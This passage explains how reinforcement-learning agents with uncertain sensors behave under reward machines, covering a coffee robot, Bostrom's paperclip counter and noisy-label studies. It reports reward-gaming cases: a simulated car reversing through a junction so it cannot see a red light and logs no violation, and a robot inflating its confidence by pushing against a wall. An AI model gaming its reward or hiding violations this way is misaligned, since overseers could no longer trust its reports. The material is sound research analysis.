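A penalty of 0.001 per repeat stops the robot after three. In general, the robot makes n repeats, where n is the largest whole number for which 0.01/2ⁿ exceeds the penalty. Reducing the penalty to one in a million only raises this to 13, so the designer doesn't have to choose it precisely. But the robot then stops while some doubt remains, and the translation no longer preserves optimality. That is unavoidable here because the policy with the highest chance of success never stops, so the designer has to decide how much certainty is enough.

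The robot has reason to continue for longer when the reward is repeated. With γ = 0.99, a successful delivery is worth 100 instead of 1, so the same penalty of 0.001 allows nine repeats.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom illustrates the problem with an agent that has to make a fixed number of paperclips. Its goal is bounded, but it can never be certain that it has made the right number, so it keeps recounting them. Since a recount doesn't change the number of paperclips, it is useful only if the agent would correct any mistake it found. The coffee robot can check its delivery in the same way. If each check catches a failed delivery half the time, and the robot then reliably delivers another cup, a check halves the doubt just as a repeat does, and the table applies unchanged.

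### Reward machines with noisy labels

Agents with imperfect sensors already show related behaviour. In *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated mining robot to dig up gold and take it to a depot for a reward of 1. The robot can't reliably tell gold from worthless pyrite. It has only an estimate of the probability that digging in each square yields gold. The true reward is available during training but not afterwards.

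The researchers compared three ways for the robot to keep track of the reward machine's state:

- It can treat anything with a probability of at least 50% as true. This robot dug at a nearby square that it rated at 60%, took itself to have gold and went straight to the depot. The square held pyrite.
- It can update a probability after every dig, as if each dig were independent evidence. At a square rated at 30%, its belief that it has gold rises to 51% after two digs and to 1 − 0.7ᵏ after k digs. This robot dug in the same places again and again before leaving.
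- It can learn to estimate the machine's state from the whole history. In this small test, the researchers simply programmed the robot to ignore repeated digs at the same square. It dug at several different squares and then left.

The mining robot's repeated digging resembles Bostrom's recounting, but it is a worse mistake. Recounting reduces a real doubt by a tiny amount. A square either has gold or doesn't, so digging there again leaves the true probability at 30% and only raises a number in the robot's memory. Digging at several squares makes sense, because each new square adds to the chance of success.

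The same error can also make an agent stop too soon. In another test, a cleaning robot has to make sure three kitchen chores are done, and each has a one-in-three chance of being done already. A robot that treats every step as independent evidence raises its estimated probability that a given chore is done to 1 − (2/3)ᵗ after t steps outside the kitchen, or 98% after ten. This robot wandered outside the kitchen and never did the chores.

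Uncertainty about whether it has failed can mislead an agent just as much. A simulated car with only a forward-facing camera lost reward if it ran a red light. The version that treats likely facts as certain drove through the junction in reverse, so it couldn't see the light. Because the light was red less than half the time, this version assumed it wasn't red and recorded no violation in its memory.

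Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, make the reward itself depend on belief. Their agent learns the reward machine from noisy labels while it trains. If b is its belief that the machine is in the accepting state and f its belief that it is in the failed state, the reward at each step is

(change in b) − (change in f).

As with potential-based bonuses, the intermediate values cancel when the rewards are summed, so the total is the final value of b − f minus its initial value. If both beliefs start at 0, the total always lies between −1 and 1, and a second delivery can add reward only by reducing whatever doubt remains after the first.

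But the agent can earn this reward by becoming more confident without good reason. In an example by Parac and colleagues, a robot's coffee sensor is right 99% of the time, but coffee is rare in the building, so when the sensor detects coffee, the robot is only 65% confident that it has some. If the robot pushes against a wall for two more steps and the sensor gives the same reading, its confidence rises to 96%, although it has learned nothing new. If it could recognise the office with certainty, the delivery would earn it about 0.96 instead of 0.65. Parac and colleagues acknowledge this flaw and report that it had little effect in their experiments.

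One reason may be that their runs stop as soon as the agent's belief that the task is over, in success or failure, reaches 50%, so the agent has little opportunity to inflate it further. But this rule can also end a run too soon, because false detections accumulate. If noise adds a false success with probability 0.2% at each step, the belief passes 50% after 347 steps even if the robot never goes near the coffee. In a test with noise on all the relevant sensors, the learned machine did better than one written by hand. Parac and colleagues explain that the learned machine built up this false belief more slowly, so fewer runs ended too soon.

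Their method also assumes that the environment reports with certainty when a run has ended and whether the agent succeeded. An earlier version, in *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels* (Parać, Nodari and colleagues, 2024), makes the same assumption about endings. According to the 2026 paper, the assumption is reasonable if, for example, a human supervisor can judge whether the task is complete. With such a supervisor, the run is over after a success, so the robot has no doubt left to reduce.

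Without one, the designer can end the run at a chosen level of belief. If the coffee robot's beliefs are accurate, a threshold of 99% ends the run after the first delivery and leaves one run in a hundred without coffee. A threshold of 99.9% takes four more deliveries. Both thresholds stop the repeated deliveries without a penalty in the reward, but a robot that can raise its belief by pushing against a wall will reach either one too early.
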